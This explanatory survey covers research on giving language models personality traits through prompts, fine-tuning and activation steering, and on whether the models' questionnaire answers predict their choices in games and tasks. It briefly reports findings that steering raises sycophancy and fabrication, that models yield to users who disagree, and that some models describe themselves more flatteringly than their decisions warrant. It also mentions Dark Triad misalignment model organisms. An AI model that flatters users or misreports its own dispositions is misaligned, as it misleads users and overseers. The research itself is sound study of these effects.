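# Induced personality traits and their effects on language model choices in games and agentic tasks

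## Traits, choices and the question the experiments ask

An induced trait is a personality characteristic that experimenters deliberately give a language model, the type of text-generating system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A few sentences at the start of a conversation are enough to make a model write like a timid clerk or a boastful salesman. Researchers can also train a trait into a model or alter the model's internal activity while it runs. They then put the model in a situation that requires a decision, such as a bargaining game, a gamble or a programming job, and record what it does. Most of the vocabulary and many of the tests come from personality psychology.

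*Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents* (Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical experiment, in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. Against one opponent, a script that defected in every round, defecting earned one point per round and cooperating earned nothing. With its agreeableness set to the maximum, 5 on a five-point scale, GPT-4o cooperated with this opponent more than under any other trait setting and had its lowest overall score, while the later GPT-5 cooperated less.

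This looks like a generous character being exploited, but a model that merely matched words would play the same way. Besides a number, the persona prompt, the text that sets out the character, included the description "highly cooperative and trusting", and one of the two moves in the game was called "Cooperate". The experiments therefore have to address two questions. The first is whether an induced trait changes what a model decides, or only its wording and its description of itself. If decisions do change, the second is whether the model has acquired something like a disposition or has followed an instruction.

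The answer matters to anyone who gives a personality to an agent, meaning a model that takes a series of actions, often with tools, to complete a task. Developers already build agents for software engineering and financial modelling, as *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) notes. A company that makes its negotiating agent friendly would want to know if the agent also concedes too easily, just as a bank that writes "cautious" into an investment agent's prompt would want to know if the agent takes fewer risks.

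### Traits in people

Psychologists define a personality trait as a relatively stable pattern of emotion, motivation, thought and behaviour in response to certain kinds of situation. *Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) adopts a definition that also makes the pattern probabilistic, so an agreeable person is more likely than others to forgive a late friend, but may not. Stability is the hardest part of the definition to meet. Experimenters name an induced trait after the one they tried to produce, so the name doesn't guarantee that the trait is stable.

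The Big Five, the most widely used scheme for describing personality, has five broad dimensions. The sample items below come from the questionnaire that Sakai and colleagues gave their models.

- Openness: curiosity, imagination and a taste for new ideas ("Is curious about lots of different things").
- Conscientiousness: organisation, self-discipline and reliability ("Makes plans and sticks to them").
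- Extraversion: sociability, energy and a liking for stimulation ("Talks a lot").
- Agreeableness: compassion, trust and cooperativeness ("Forgives others easily").
- Neuroticism: proneness to worry, stress and unstable moods ("Worries a lot").

A rival scheme, HEXACO, has six dimensions. Its main addition is honesty-humility, which is associated with being fair and honest when one could profit from behaving otherwise. *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games* compared a game in which people divide money between themselves and a partner with one in which they can give the partner money at no cost to themselves. People who scored high on honesty-humility gave more than others in the first game but not in the second. A trait can therefore be real and still not affect choices in a task that gives no opportunity to express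 it.

The Dark Triad covers three antisocial traits: Machiavellianism (strategic manipulation and flexible morals), narcissism (grandiosity and a touchy ego) and psychopathy (shallow feeling for others and disturbed relationships). Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, call these traits subclinical, meaning that they vary across the general population and that a high score is not a diagnosis. People who score high on them tend to score low on agreeableness and honesty-humility.

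### Questionnaires and behavioural tasks

A personality questionnaire collects self-reports. The version of the Big Five Inventory that Sakai and colleagues used has 44 short statements, eight to ten for each trait, which the respondent rates from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The score for a trait is the average of its ratings, after reversing those for items such as "Is sometimes rude to others". A model can fill in the same questionnaire. Over 20 runs without a persona, GPT-4o averaged 4.27 on agreeableness, compared with 3.66 in a large human sample.

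A behavioural task records a choice. Lulla and colleagues gave human volunteers the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, in which each pump of a balloon adds money to the pot until the player cashes in or the balloon bursts. The number of pumps measures risk-taking. In their deception task, participants send a message to someone who knows less than they do, and lying benefits the sender at the receiver's expense.

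For people, answering a personality questionnaire is saying something, and making a move in a game is doing something. The distinction is less clear for a language model, which also chooses "Defect" by producing a word. But the effects still differ, because a questionnaire answer describes the model, while a move in a game changes the score and can change what the opponent does next, and an agent's command may delete a file.

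Experimenters often use the questionnaire as a manipulation check, a test of whether the induced trait registered at all. This test is easy to pass, because a model whose prompt calls it cooperative only has to read that prompt to agree that it "likes to cooperate".

Neither questionnaires nor behavioral tasks are simply better. *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* points out that a questionnaire asks about a person's typical conduct, whereas a task records a single performance, often the person's best. Tasks are also noisy. *Self report and behavioral measures* (2020) lists the participant's mood, the lighting and the presence of other people among the sources of noise. For models, noise comes from the exact wording of the prompt and the randomness of text generation. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues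 (2025) ran each test 27 times per model to average out some of this noise, with three repeats for each combination of three system prompts and three randomness settings.

### How strongly traits predict choices

Researchers usually express the link between a trait and a behaviour as a correlation, *r*, which ranges from −1 to 1. At 1, people's scores on the two measures rise together in a perfect straight line. At −1, one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises, and at 0 the scores have no straight-line relationship. Squaring *r* gives the variance explained, which is the share of the variation in people's behaviour that their trait scores account for. A correlation of .20 explains .20 × .20 = .04, or 4%, of the variance.

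That is about how strongly a broad trait correlates with a specific behaviour in people. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) puts the upper limit at roughly .20 and traces that figure to the psychologist Walter Mischel's 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*. But the passage from the book that Funder (2009) quotes in *Persons, behaviors and situations* gives a range of .20 to .30, and a later author raised the top to .40. The low figure still holds up well for economic games. Thielmann and colleagues pooled 770 studies and 51 traits, and found average correlations with generous or cooperative play from −.18 to .26.

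Even small correlations can improve predictions. Funder notes that a correlation between .30 and .40 is enough to get a yes-or-no prediction right 65 to 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The same conversion gives 60% for a correlation of .20. Traits also predict behavior far better over the long run than on a single occasion. *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* uses this difference to reconcile psychologists who believe in traits with those who stress circumstances. People are fairly consistent in games too. Thielmann and colleagues cite correlations of about .70 to .80 when the same people play the same game again, and about .40 between one game and another.

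Specific questions, such as whether people intend to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game, predict behaviour better than general ones, such as whether they see themselves as cautious. *Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour* (Armitage and Conner, 2001) reviews research on a theory that predicts actions from such specific intentions. It reports an average correlation of .47 between intention and behaviour, which means that intention explained 22% of the variance. The correlation is probably higher partly because people often reported both their intentions and their behaviour. Intention and a sense of control over the action together explained 31% of the variance when participants reported their own behaviour, and about 20% when researchers observed it.

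Funder warns that narrow measures explain less the closer they come to the behaviour they predict. We learn almost nothing from being told that somebody dominates business meetings because of a tendency to dominate business meetings. Similarly, a persona prompt that makes a model "cooperative" may predict cooperation very well but explain little about it.

Researchers comparing two conditions often report Cohen's *d* instead of a correlation. Cohen's *d* is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how far individual scores typically lie from their average. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For two groups of equal size, *d* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²), so a correlation of .20 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.4, and a correlation of .47 to about 1.1.

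In model experiments, a modest shift in behaviour can produce a very large *d* when the runs in each batch are nearly identical. In the agreeableness scores above, GPT-4o's average is 0.61 points higher than the human average. That gap is 0.85 standard deviations when measured against the variation among people (SD 0.72), but 1.9 when measured against the variation among GPT-4o's 20 runs (SD 0.32).

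The settings are also extreme. An agreeableness of 1 is about 3.7 standard deviations below the human average, a level almost no real person has. Human correlations describe ordinary differences between people, so a model whose correlation exceeds .20 under such extreme settings does not necessarily have a stronger link between trait and choice than people do.

### Four possible results

An induced trait may change only how a model describes itself. Han and colleagues found something close to this when they prompted models towards an agreeable persona. The prompts strongly raised the models' self-reported agreeableness (a regression coefficient of 3.95) but had almost no effect on how readily they abandoned an answer when a user disagreed (0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero). Kocielnik and colleagues later gave 11 models 30 different characters each. The characters made the models'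 self-reports more consistent from one conversation to the next but did not bring their behaviour into line with those reports.

Choices may also change because the prompt names them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Sakai and colleagues found that agreeableness affected cooperation far more than the other four traits did. This fits research on humans, but it could also be simple word-matching, since only the prompt's description of agreeableness contained the word "cooperative". Removing that word, or giving the moves neutral names, would help separate the two explanations.

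A more interesting possibility is that an induced trait changes choices across unrelated tasks in the direction the trait predicts, as a general disposition would. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* reports a possible example. GPT-4o was risk-neutral by default, and changing its openness shifted its choices between gambles and sure sums in a pattern resembling the human one, even though the definition of openness does not mention gambling. However, this is only one kind of task, and the older GPT-4-Turbo did not show the pattern consistently. A convincing case would need several tasks that share no vocabulary with the prompt or with each other.

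Finally, choices may change in ways that nobody intended, an effect known as spillover. Kocielnik and colleagues cite an experiment in which training models to be warm made them less accurate about facts, a change that a test of warmth alone would not detect. The same intervention can produce several of these results at once, such as a real shift in cooperation and an unwanted one in honesty, so researchers cannot distinguish them with a single questionnaire or game.

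## How a trait is put into a model: prompts, training and activation steering

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the text so far and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned during training. As it runs, the model computes temporary numbers called activations. An experimenter can induce a trait by adding words to the text, changing the weights or altering the activations.

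### Prompts

The most systematic persona prompts come from a list of adjectives. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg worked from the idea that ordinary vocabulary records the important differences between people. He compiled 70 pairs of opposites, such as silent and talkative, that capture the Big Five. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) used this list to build prompts in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. They matched the pairs to the 30 narrower facets in a long Big Five questionnaire, the IPIP-NEO, and a specialist in psychological testing wrote new pairs to fill the gaps, for a total of 104. Qualifiers set the strength of each trait at one of nine levels. For unkind and kind, the levels are "extremely unkind", "very unkind", "unkind", "a bit unkind", "neither unkind nor kind", and then the same steps up to "extremely kind".

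Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026), in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, used seven pairs of opposite adjectives for each trait. Their prompt for agreeableness at level 2 described the model as "very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish, very distrustful, very cold, very harsh, very unsympathetic". The level 8 prompt used the opposite adjectives, also with "very". They preferred adjective lists to free descriptions because lists leave the experimenter fewer wording choices that might affect the result. A short list also covers much of a trait because, as *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) points out, each adjective is a typical marker of its trait.

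Some of these adjectives also describe the actions that researchers want to measure, as "cooperative" did in Sakai and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma. This overlap between the prompt and the measured action is known as lexical leakage, and it affects traits other than agreeableness. *LMLPA* (2024), which uses a five-step version of the same method, lists "thrifty" and "cautious" among its markers of high conscientiousness, and "extravagant" and "rash" among its markers of low conscientiousness. A model that gambles less when prompted with the high-conscientiousness markers may just be following the word "cautious". Words such as "cold" and "harsh" also carry disapproval, which may have its own effect.

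A numerical prompt, such as one that sets agreeableness at 4 out of 5, doesn't specify how a model set to 4 should behave differently from one set to 3. *SAC* (2025) therefore attaches hand-picked adjectives to each of its five levels, so its prompts still rely on words. It also divides intensity into five components (frequency, depth, threshold, effort and willingness), each with its own score. *Structured Personality Control and Adaptation for LLM Agents* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) distributes a total weight of 1 across eight character types from Carl Jung's psychology. The dominant type gets more than 0.30, a supporting type gets between 0.06 and 0.30, and each of the rest gets at most 0.06. These limits keep the profile consistent, but the model still has to translate a weight of 0.30 into behavior.

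A trait can be described in free text, without numbers or stock adjectives. To induce low agreeableness, Keluskar and colleagues described the model as "direct, candid, independent-minded, skeptical of consensus" and said that it preferred efficiency to diplomacy. But another team would describe the same trait differently, and there would be no way to tell whether the two descriptions were equally strong. Many experimenters have borrowed sentences from personality questionnaires. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BIG5-CHAT*, object that a sentence such as "You are the life of the party" makes no sense for a model, because models don't go to parties. A more serious problem is that researchers often test the trait with the same questionnaire they took the sentences from.

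### Training

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples. For each example, the training program adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the desired response more probable. The examples can be questionnaire answers or conversations that show the trait. Lulla and colleagues, for instance, fine-tuned models on Dark Triad questionnaires.

BIG5-CHAT is a set of 100,000 such conversations, each a single exchange. Li and colleagues started with 846,304 Facebook posts, each labelled with its author's Big Five scores. They fine-tuned five copies of a small Llama 3 model on the posts, one copy for each trait, to write like people at the high or low end. These specialist copies then guided a base model as it wrote replies in 10,000 everyday social scenarios. At every step both models score each possible next token, and the program combines the scores:

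combined score = base score + γ × specialist score

A larger γ gives the specialist more influence. With 10,000 scenarios, five traits and two levels of each trait, the procedure yields 100,000 replies. People wrote the posts behind the dataset, but not its dialogues. Li and colleagues tested the specialists by having them complete Facebook posts. A classifier recognised the intended trait level in 80% of the specialists' completions and in 59% of those GPT-4o-mini wrote from a prompt. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

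Li and colleagues trained models on the dialogues in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning makes the replies with the desired trait more probable. Direct preference optimisation makes each of those replies more probable relative to a reply from the opposite end of the trait. They compared both methods with plain instructions on a Big Five questionnaire scored from 1 to 5. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the average score was 5.0 for all three methods when the target was high. When the target was low, the average was 1.6 with instructions, 1.3 with supervised fine-tuning and 1.4 with preference optimisation. Training therefore did better than instructions only on low targets, where there was little room for improvement.

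Fine-tuning can still do things that a prompt cannot. A prompt relies on what the model already associates with its words, and those words stay in the context when the model makes its choice. Fine-tuning can teach a way of behaving that nobody has described, using far more examples than a prompt can hold, and the context need not mention the trait. Wang and colleagues, summarising earlier research, write that prompts give immediate control while fine-tuning gives more stable traits. However, the BIG5-CHAT results don't show what the new weights would do alone, because Li and colleagues still named the trait and its level in the trained models' prompts.

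The disadvantage of changing a model's weights is that the change applies to every task and, unlike a prompt, can't be undone by deleting a sentence. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 59.8 on mathematics tests without a persona, but 22.1 after preference optimisation for high neuroticism. A prompt for high neuroticism lowered the score to 29.1, while supervised fine-tuning left it at 59.4. The harm therefore depended on the method as well as the trait. Supervised fine-tuning also raised the average across all the reasoning tests, from 54.5 to about 60 for high trait levels and 59 for low ones. Since high and low levels brought similar gains, most of the improvement probably came from something other than personality.

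### Activation steering

At each layer of a model, every token has an activation, a list of often thousands of numbers that encodes the token and its context. Activation steering changes these numbers while the model runs and leaves the weights alone. The standard recipe begins with two sets of responses from the same model, one under a prompt for the trait and the other under a prompt for its opposite. The researcher records the activations at a chosen layer and subtracts one average from the other:

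*v* = mean(activations under high trait) − mean(activations under low trait)

Whatever the two sets have in common cancels out, leaving a direction associated with the trait. If each activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for the high set and (1, 1) for the low set, *v* would be (2, 0). The researcher then removes the trait prompts, gives the model an ordinary task and adds a multiple of *v* at the chosen layer:

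new activation = old activation + α*v*

With α at 1.5, an activation of (0, 4) becomes (3, 4). A negative α pushes the model away from the trait.

Persona vectors are directions of this kind that an automated procedure builds from a plain-language description of a trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers can also use them to monitor a model's character or to suppress a trait that fine-tuning introduced by accident. It describes a Big Five version with a separate vector for each end of each trait, which avoids assuming that low agreeableness is simply the reverse of high agreeableness.

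In *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025) made steering vectors from contrasting prompts that began with "Your personality is 100%" or "Your personality is 0%", followed by the name of a trait. They used the first principal component of the differences in activation, the direction along which the differences varied most, rather than the average difference. They multiplied this vector by 3.5 and added it to a band of middle layers at every token. They chose middle layers because later layers respond too little to steering and earlier ones too much.

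Steering leaves no trait words in the context when the model acts, which makes it useful for separating the effects of a disposition from those of an instruction. The separation is incomplete because a direction derived from prompts containing the word "agreeableness" may preserve the model's response to that word (lexical leakage), even after the prompt is removed.

Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, derived a steering direction from the model's choices. They recorded the activations of Llama 3.3 70B while it chose between gambles and guaranteed sums, and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to separate risky choices from safe ones. They used the probe's weights as the steering direction. This is a good way to control gambling, but it reveals little about personality, because a direction learned from gambling choices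 should change those choices whether or not the model has a general tendency to take risks.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of many features, most of which are zero for any given token. Each feature gives researchers a direction they can steer along. Fan and colleagues used an autoencoder with 65,536 features, each labeled by another language model. One label was "Game theory concepts involving cooperation versus competition". To steer, they converted the activation into features, raised the ones they wanted and converted the result back. They could also see which features were active before they intervened. However, the labels do not always explain the model's behavior. When the model listed uses for a brick, one of its most active features was labeled "The Russian word for brick", which does little to explain creativity.

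Both forms of steering fail when they are too strong. Later layers were trained on activations within a certain range, and the added vector does not adjust to the sentence being written. A small addition shifts the choice of words, while a large one overwhelms the information about grammar and the facts of the task. A larger addition also amplifies anything unintended in the direction. Fan and colleagues warn that excessive steering produces nonsense and that raising one feature can activate unrelated ones. They describe choosing the strength as more art than standard practice.

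### Which traits move and which resist

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested persona vectors for 53 traits, including the Big Five, styles such as sarcasm, and qualities people might want in a therapist, a teacher or an agent. They used two models with downloadable weights, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, and raised α from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5. A language model scored each response from 0 to 100 for how strongly it expressed the trait.

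The audit divides traits into three groups. A "natural" trait scores at least 70 without steering and gains no more than 10 points from it. A "steerable" trait starts below 70 and gains at least 10. An "intractable" trait starts low and changes little with steering, or yields no usable vector. Qwen3-8B had 28 steerable traits, 24 natural ones and one intractable one. In gpt-oss-20b, 18 were steerable, 29 natural and five intractable, not counting "evil", for which the model refused to write the examples that the standard method requires. Zeng and colleagues later recovered a vector for "evil" from a retrained variant, so failing to extract a vector doesn't prove that a model lacks the trait.

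Steering increased exaggerated and undesirable styles the most. Hyperbole gained 42 points in Qwen3-8B and 46 in gpt-oss-20b. Impoliteness and making up facts each gained about 40 in Qwen3-8B, and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) gained 33 in gpt-oss-20b. All nine traits for agents, such as being resourceful, goal-oriented and ethical, were natural in both models, with average gains of 4 and 2 points. Steering sometimes reduced the trait it was meant to increase, as with humour, which fell by 27 points in gpt-oss-20b. The models differed most on general personality and style, where 16 of 19 traits were steerable in Qwen3-8B but only seven in gpt-oss-20b.

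A trait that starts at 90 can gain at most 10 points, so a small gain doesn't show that natural traits are fixed. Zeng and colleagues didn't systematically test negative multiples, so the audit can't show how easily steering would make an ethical agent less ethical. They also didn't add random vectors of the same length as a control, so it is unclear how much of each change was specific to the trait. gpt-oss-20b was both the judge and one of the models tested.

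Steering toward two traits at once also often failed to produce both. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of the 19 general traits, with each trait at full strength. Both traits remained strong in 64 pairs, one suppressed the other in 67, and both collapsed in 40. Every collapse involved two steerable traits. Some of these collapses may have happened because the combined steering was too strong, since two full-strength vectors usually make a bigger change than one.

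### Manipulation checks and dose-response

To check whether the prompts changed the intended traits, Serapio-García and colleagues gave models the 300-item IPIP-NEO personality questionnaire after prompting each of the five traits at each of the nine levels. They paired every prompt with each of 50 short biographies, which made 2,250 simulated respondents and 675,000 answers per model. The model answered each item separately, so earlier answers couldn't influence later ones.

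This design also tests for a dose-response relationship, in which a stronger intervention produces a stronger effect. In 11 of 12 models, the average rank correlation between the prompted level and the questionnaire score was at least .80. A rank correlation measures whether two quantities rise together, but not by how much. A model whose score rose only from 2.9 to 3.1 over the nine levels could have a perfect rank correlation. Serapio-García and colleagues also measured the distance between the scores at the lowest and highest levels, which can be at most 4 points, and found that only the larger models separated the extremes well. Scores for the traits they hadn't prompted stayed fairly stable, although conscientiousness and neuroticism varied more than the others.

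A questionnaire can show whether a trait was induced only if it measures that trait in the model. Before inducing any traits, Serapio-García and colleagues gave models two different Big Five questionnaires and compared the scores. The average correlation between matching traits was .90 for GPT-4o. It was zero for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 without instruction training (the stage that teaches a model to follow requests), so questionnaire scores from such a model mean very little.

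Even when questionnaire scores rise smoothly, choices may not change smoothly. Fan and colleagues offered Llama 3.3 70B either a certain 50 play-money tokens or a 50% chance of a prize whose size varied. Without a persona, the model switched to the gamble when the prize reached about 125. Calling the model "barely risky" had no effect. Calling it "slightly risky" made it gamble for prizes of only 20 to 25, which pay less than the sure option even when the gamble succeeds. Obedience to the word "risky" explains that choice better than any sensible taste for risk could. Raising two risk-related features gave a more gradual response, and the model switched at about 65 to 75 depending on the strength.

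The probe was the most precise of the three methods. With it, Fan and colleagues could place the switching point anywhere from about 30 to 200, with an average error of about 2. But at the lower end of that range, the model again took gambles that could only pay less than the sure sum, so precise control over a choice is not evidence that the choice reflects a coherent preference. Prompts can also shift choices gradually. In another game, where the model accepted or rejected a share of 100 tokens, changing the mix of worked examples in the prompt moved the lowest offer it would accept from about 10 to 40.

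| Method | Control of strength | Words left in the context | Access needed | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives with qualifiers | Nine ordered levels, though choices may jump between them | Trait adjectives, some close to the measured action | The prompt | Disapproving words may have effects of their own; other traits can shift |
| Numerical scores | Fine steps on paper, but the model must interpret them | Trait name and number, often with adjectives | The prompt | Those of any adjectives that accompany the number |
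| Free description | Coarse and hard to compare between experiments | The whole description | The prompt | Vary with the wording |
| Fine-tuning | Depends on the examples and the amount of training; hard to adjust later | None required, though experimenters may keep the trait name | The weights, or a developer's fine-tuning service | Apply to every task; can damage reasoning |
| Steering vectors, including persona vectors | Continuous, but uneven across traits | None when the model acts | The activations | Incoherence at high doses; clashes between vectors |
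| Sparse autoencoder features | Continuous | None when the model acts | The activations and a trained autoencoder | Incoherence at high doses; activation of unrelated features |

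## Whether self-described traits predict what a model does

Early tests gave reason to doubt that a model's questionnaire answers predict much about its choices. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, gave eight models standard Big Five and Dark Triad questionnaires. The models refused about half the items when they could answer freely, and reversing the order of the answer options changed more than 60% of their answers.

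Lee and colleagues responded with TRAIT, a test of 8,000 multiple-choice questions about concrete situations. For example, the item "I'm outgoing and sociable" became a question from someone who walks to clear their mind but finds it less peaceful with friends along. The answer options include walking alone and keeping the walks social. Refusals fell to about 3%, and reordering the options changed about half as many answers as before. But TRAIT still records only a model's answers about situations, not its behavior in them. Later experiments compared questionnaire answers with behavior in tasks.

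### Questionnaires against behaviour

Han and colleagues gave 12 instruction-trained models the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire about self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and persist with goals. The models ranged from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Instruction training had made most self-reported traits steadier, and the traits correlated much as they do in people, with higher conscientiousness accompanying higher self-regulation. The models then did four tasks from psychology.

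- In the Columbia Card Task, the model decides how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. Good cards earn points, while a bad card costs points and ends the game, so turning over more cards means taking more risk.
- In an implicit bias test, the model assigns words such as "peace" and "hostile" to one of two social groups. The score measures how consistently it gives one group the pleasant words.
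- In a confidence test, the model answers a factual question, rates its confidence from 0 to 10, and then rates the same answer again. This gives one measure of overconfidence and another of inconsistency.
- In a conformity test, which follows Solomon Asch's experiments on group pressure, the model answers a moral dilemma with yes or no. It then sees the dilemma again, this time with a user who favours the opposite answer. The score is how often it switches.

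For most pairs of trait and task, research on people suggests which direction the link should run. Extraverts, for instance, tend to take more risks. In the models, about 24% of the links between self-reported traits and behaviour were statistically significant, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Only 52% of the significant links ran in the human direction, which is about what a coin toss would give. The self-reports therefore probably carried some information about behaviour, but not what the names of the traits would suggest. For example, higher self-reported agreeableness went with less conformity among the small models and more among the large ones.

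The links between self-described traits and behavior matched the direction seen in humans 64% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, compared with 43 to 50% for the smaller Llama and Qwen models. Only Qwen3 235B's result was reliably above 50%.

The coefficients for the agreeable persona, 3.95 for self-reported agreeableness and 0.03 for conformity, come from a regression that uses a score to predict whether the persona was present, rather than the reverse. An increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 52 (*e* to the power 3.95). The same increase in conformity multiplied them by 1.03, which could easily be due to chance (*p* = .67). Han and colleagues tested three wordings of the persona. The coefficient for conformity ranged from −0.05 to 0.32 and was significant at 0.32,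 so the wording mattered somewhat.

A persona high in self-regulation similarly raised the models' self-reported self-regulation but did not reliably change how many cards they turned over. On the questionnaires, it raised conscientiousness even more than self-regulation, and it lowered agreeableness and openness.

### Intentions about a specific action

Kocielnik and colleagues, an overlapping team, suspected that the Big Five was too general to predict behaviour. They compared it with questions based on the Theory of Planned Behaviour, which holds that a person's intention to do something leads them to do it. Three beliefs shape the intention: whether the action is a good idea (attitude), whether others expect it (subjective norm) and whether the person is able to do it (perceived control). Each question specifies the action, its target, the context and the time.

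For each task, Kocielnik and colleagues wrote two policies, which in the card game were avoiding losses and seeking gains. They asked 11 models how strongly they endorsed each policy, then gave them the task in the same conversation. The questionnaire gave no sign that a task would follow, and the task included no instruction to be consistent.

On the three tasks that involve deliberate choice (the card game, conformity and confidence), the specific answers correlated with behaviour at .40 on average, which is within the usual range for correlations between intentions and behaviour in people. The most predictive Big Five traits reached only .06 or .07. Of the 88 correlations between a Big Five trait and a task, three were significant, and two of those were in the wrong direction.

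The .40 has two possible explanations. Training may have given the model a stable tendency that shapes both its answers and its behaviour, which Kocielnik and colleagues call a common cause. Or the answers may have primed the behaviour, since a model that has just endorsed independent judgement still has that endorsement in its context when it reaches the moral dilemmas. Putting the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations removes the priming, but a stable tendency should still connect the answers to the behaviour.

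The table's middle columns give the correlation between the specific answers and behaviour. The last column shows how well behaviour matched between the two kinds of session.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Match between sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Conformity | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Card game | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

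Conformity is the clearest case of priming. The models gave in to the user 55% of the time with no questionnaire, 43% of the time after questions about deferring when uncertain, and almost never after questions about independent judgement. For Qwen3 235B, the exception in the earlier experiment, the average correlation across all tasks fell from .72 to −.14 once the conversations were separate.

Even the Big Five questionnaire, which mentions none of the tasks, changed what the models did next. It cut the rate of giving in from 55% to 17% and raised the average number of cards from 8.9 to 13.2. Experimenters who use a questionnaire as a manipulation check should therefore give it in a separate conversation so that it doesn't become part of the treatment.

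The link for confidence mostly remained in separate conversations, which suggests a common cause, but it came largely from three models. Claude 4.5 Haiku, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.3 70B had correlations between .86 and .97, while seven others had correlations of .15 or below. Across all four tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B still showed a clearly positive link in separate conversations.

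The negative correlation for implicit bias is harder to interpret. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that safety training teaches models to express unbiased intentions but leaves stereotyped associations in place, and they compare this with people whose efforts to suppress a bias backfire. A simpler explanation is that the analysis scores how well the behaviour fits the policy in question. A model that endorses sorting without bias, rejects sorting by intuition and then sorts stereotypically in every session will produce a negative correlation, even if its intentions have no effect on its bias. When Kocielnik and colleagues compared matched pairs of sessions using the raw bias scores, the strong negative correlation disappeared.

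The .40 figure calls for similar caution. For conformity and confidence, the data fall into two clusters, one for each policy, so much of the correlation reflects a jump between policies and doesn't show that a slightly stronger intention leads to slightly more of the behaviour. The card game does show a gradual relationship, and its correlation rose from .22 to .46 in the matched comparison. It therefore provides the best evidence of a graded link, though only within a single conversation, even though its headline figure is the weakest of the three.

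Persona prompts didn't restore the link between models' answers and their behaviour where it had disappeared across separate conversations. With the 30 characters, such as "A former Olympic discus thrower", the correlation between openness scores from two conversations rose from .01 to .61. But none of the nine models that had lost the link regained it, and the average correlation for confidence fell from .53 to .38. This is a weak test of induced traits because most of the characters are occupations and interests, and it's unclear how these should affect behaviour such as giving in to a stranger about a moral dilemma.

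### Scenarios that work in people

When a model's self-described traits don't predict its choices, the tasks may be at fault if they don't bring out those traits even in people. Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) therefore tested the scenarios in *ActTraitBench* on human volunteers first. They revised or replaced scenarios over three rounds and kept 11, each tied to one narrow facet of the Big Five, such as sociability or trust. In each scenario, people's decisions correlated with their questionnaire scores for the facet, from .21 for trust to .54 for productiveness. Selecting scenarios over several rounds probably made these correlations somewhat stronger than they would be in a new sample.

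Each scenario asks for a number from 0 to 99, such as how much extra to pay for something, and then for a short explanation. GPT-5.4 reads both and gives a trait score from 1 to 5, which Yang and colleagues adjust to match the distribution of human scores. They then compare decisions with self-reports:

gap = average over the five traits of (questionnaire score − decision score)²

The gap between self-reports and decisions was 0.445 for humans and larger for 11 of the 14 models, reaching 2.17 for MiniMax M2.5. GLM-5 rated itself 1.08 for neuroticism, but its decisions scored 3.39. The 2.31 difference accounts for at least 1.07 (2.31² ÷ 5) of its total gap of 1.79. Most of the models described themselves as calmer than their decisions suggested, as one would expect if training rewards flattering self-descriptions. A small gap can be misleading. Qwen3 1.7B had the smallest, 0.19, because both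 its self-reports and its decisions stayed near the middle of the scale.

Yang and colleagues call this the knowledge–decision gap. The name fits their persona experiment better, because the prompt in that experiment tells the model which trait it has. They set each trait to a target of 4 (high) or 2 (low) and measured how far the model's scores were from it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed the targets by an average of 0.31 points on the questionnaire and 0.54 in its decisions. In 12 of the 14 models, decisions were further from the targets than self-reports were.

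The personas moved decisions towards the targets, though less far than they moved self-reports. A model that ignored its persona would miss the two targets by at least 1 point on average, since a score of 3, for example, is 1 point from both 2 and 4. In 13 of the 14 models, the average miss was below 0.8. Some of the movement may be in the models' explanations rather than their choices, because GPT-5.4 scores the explanation along with the number, and a model can sound sociable while choosing an unsociable number.

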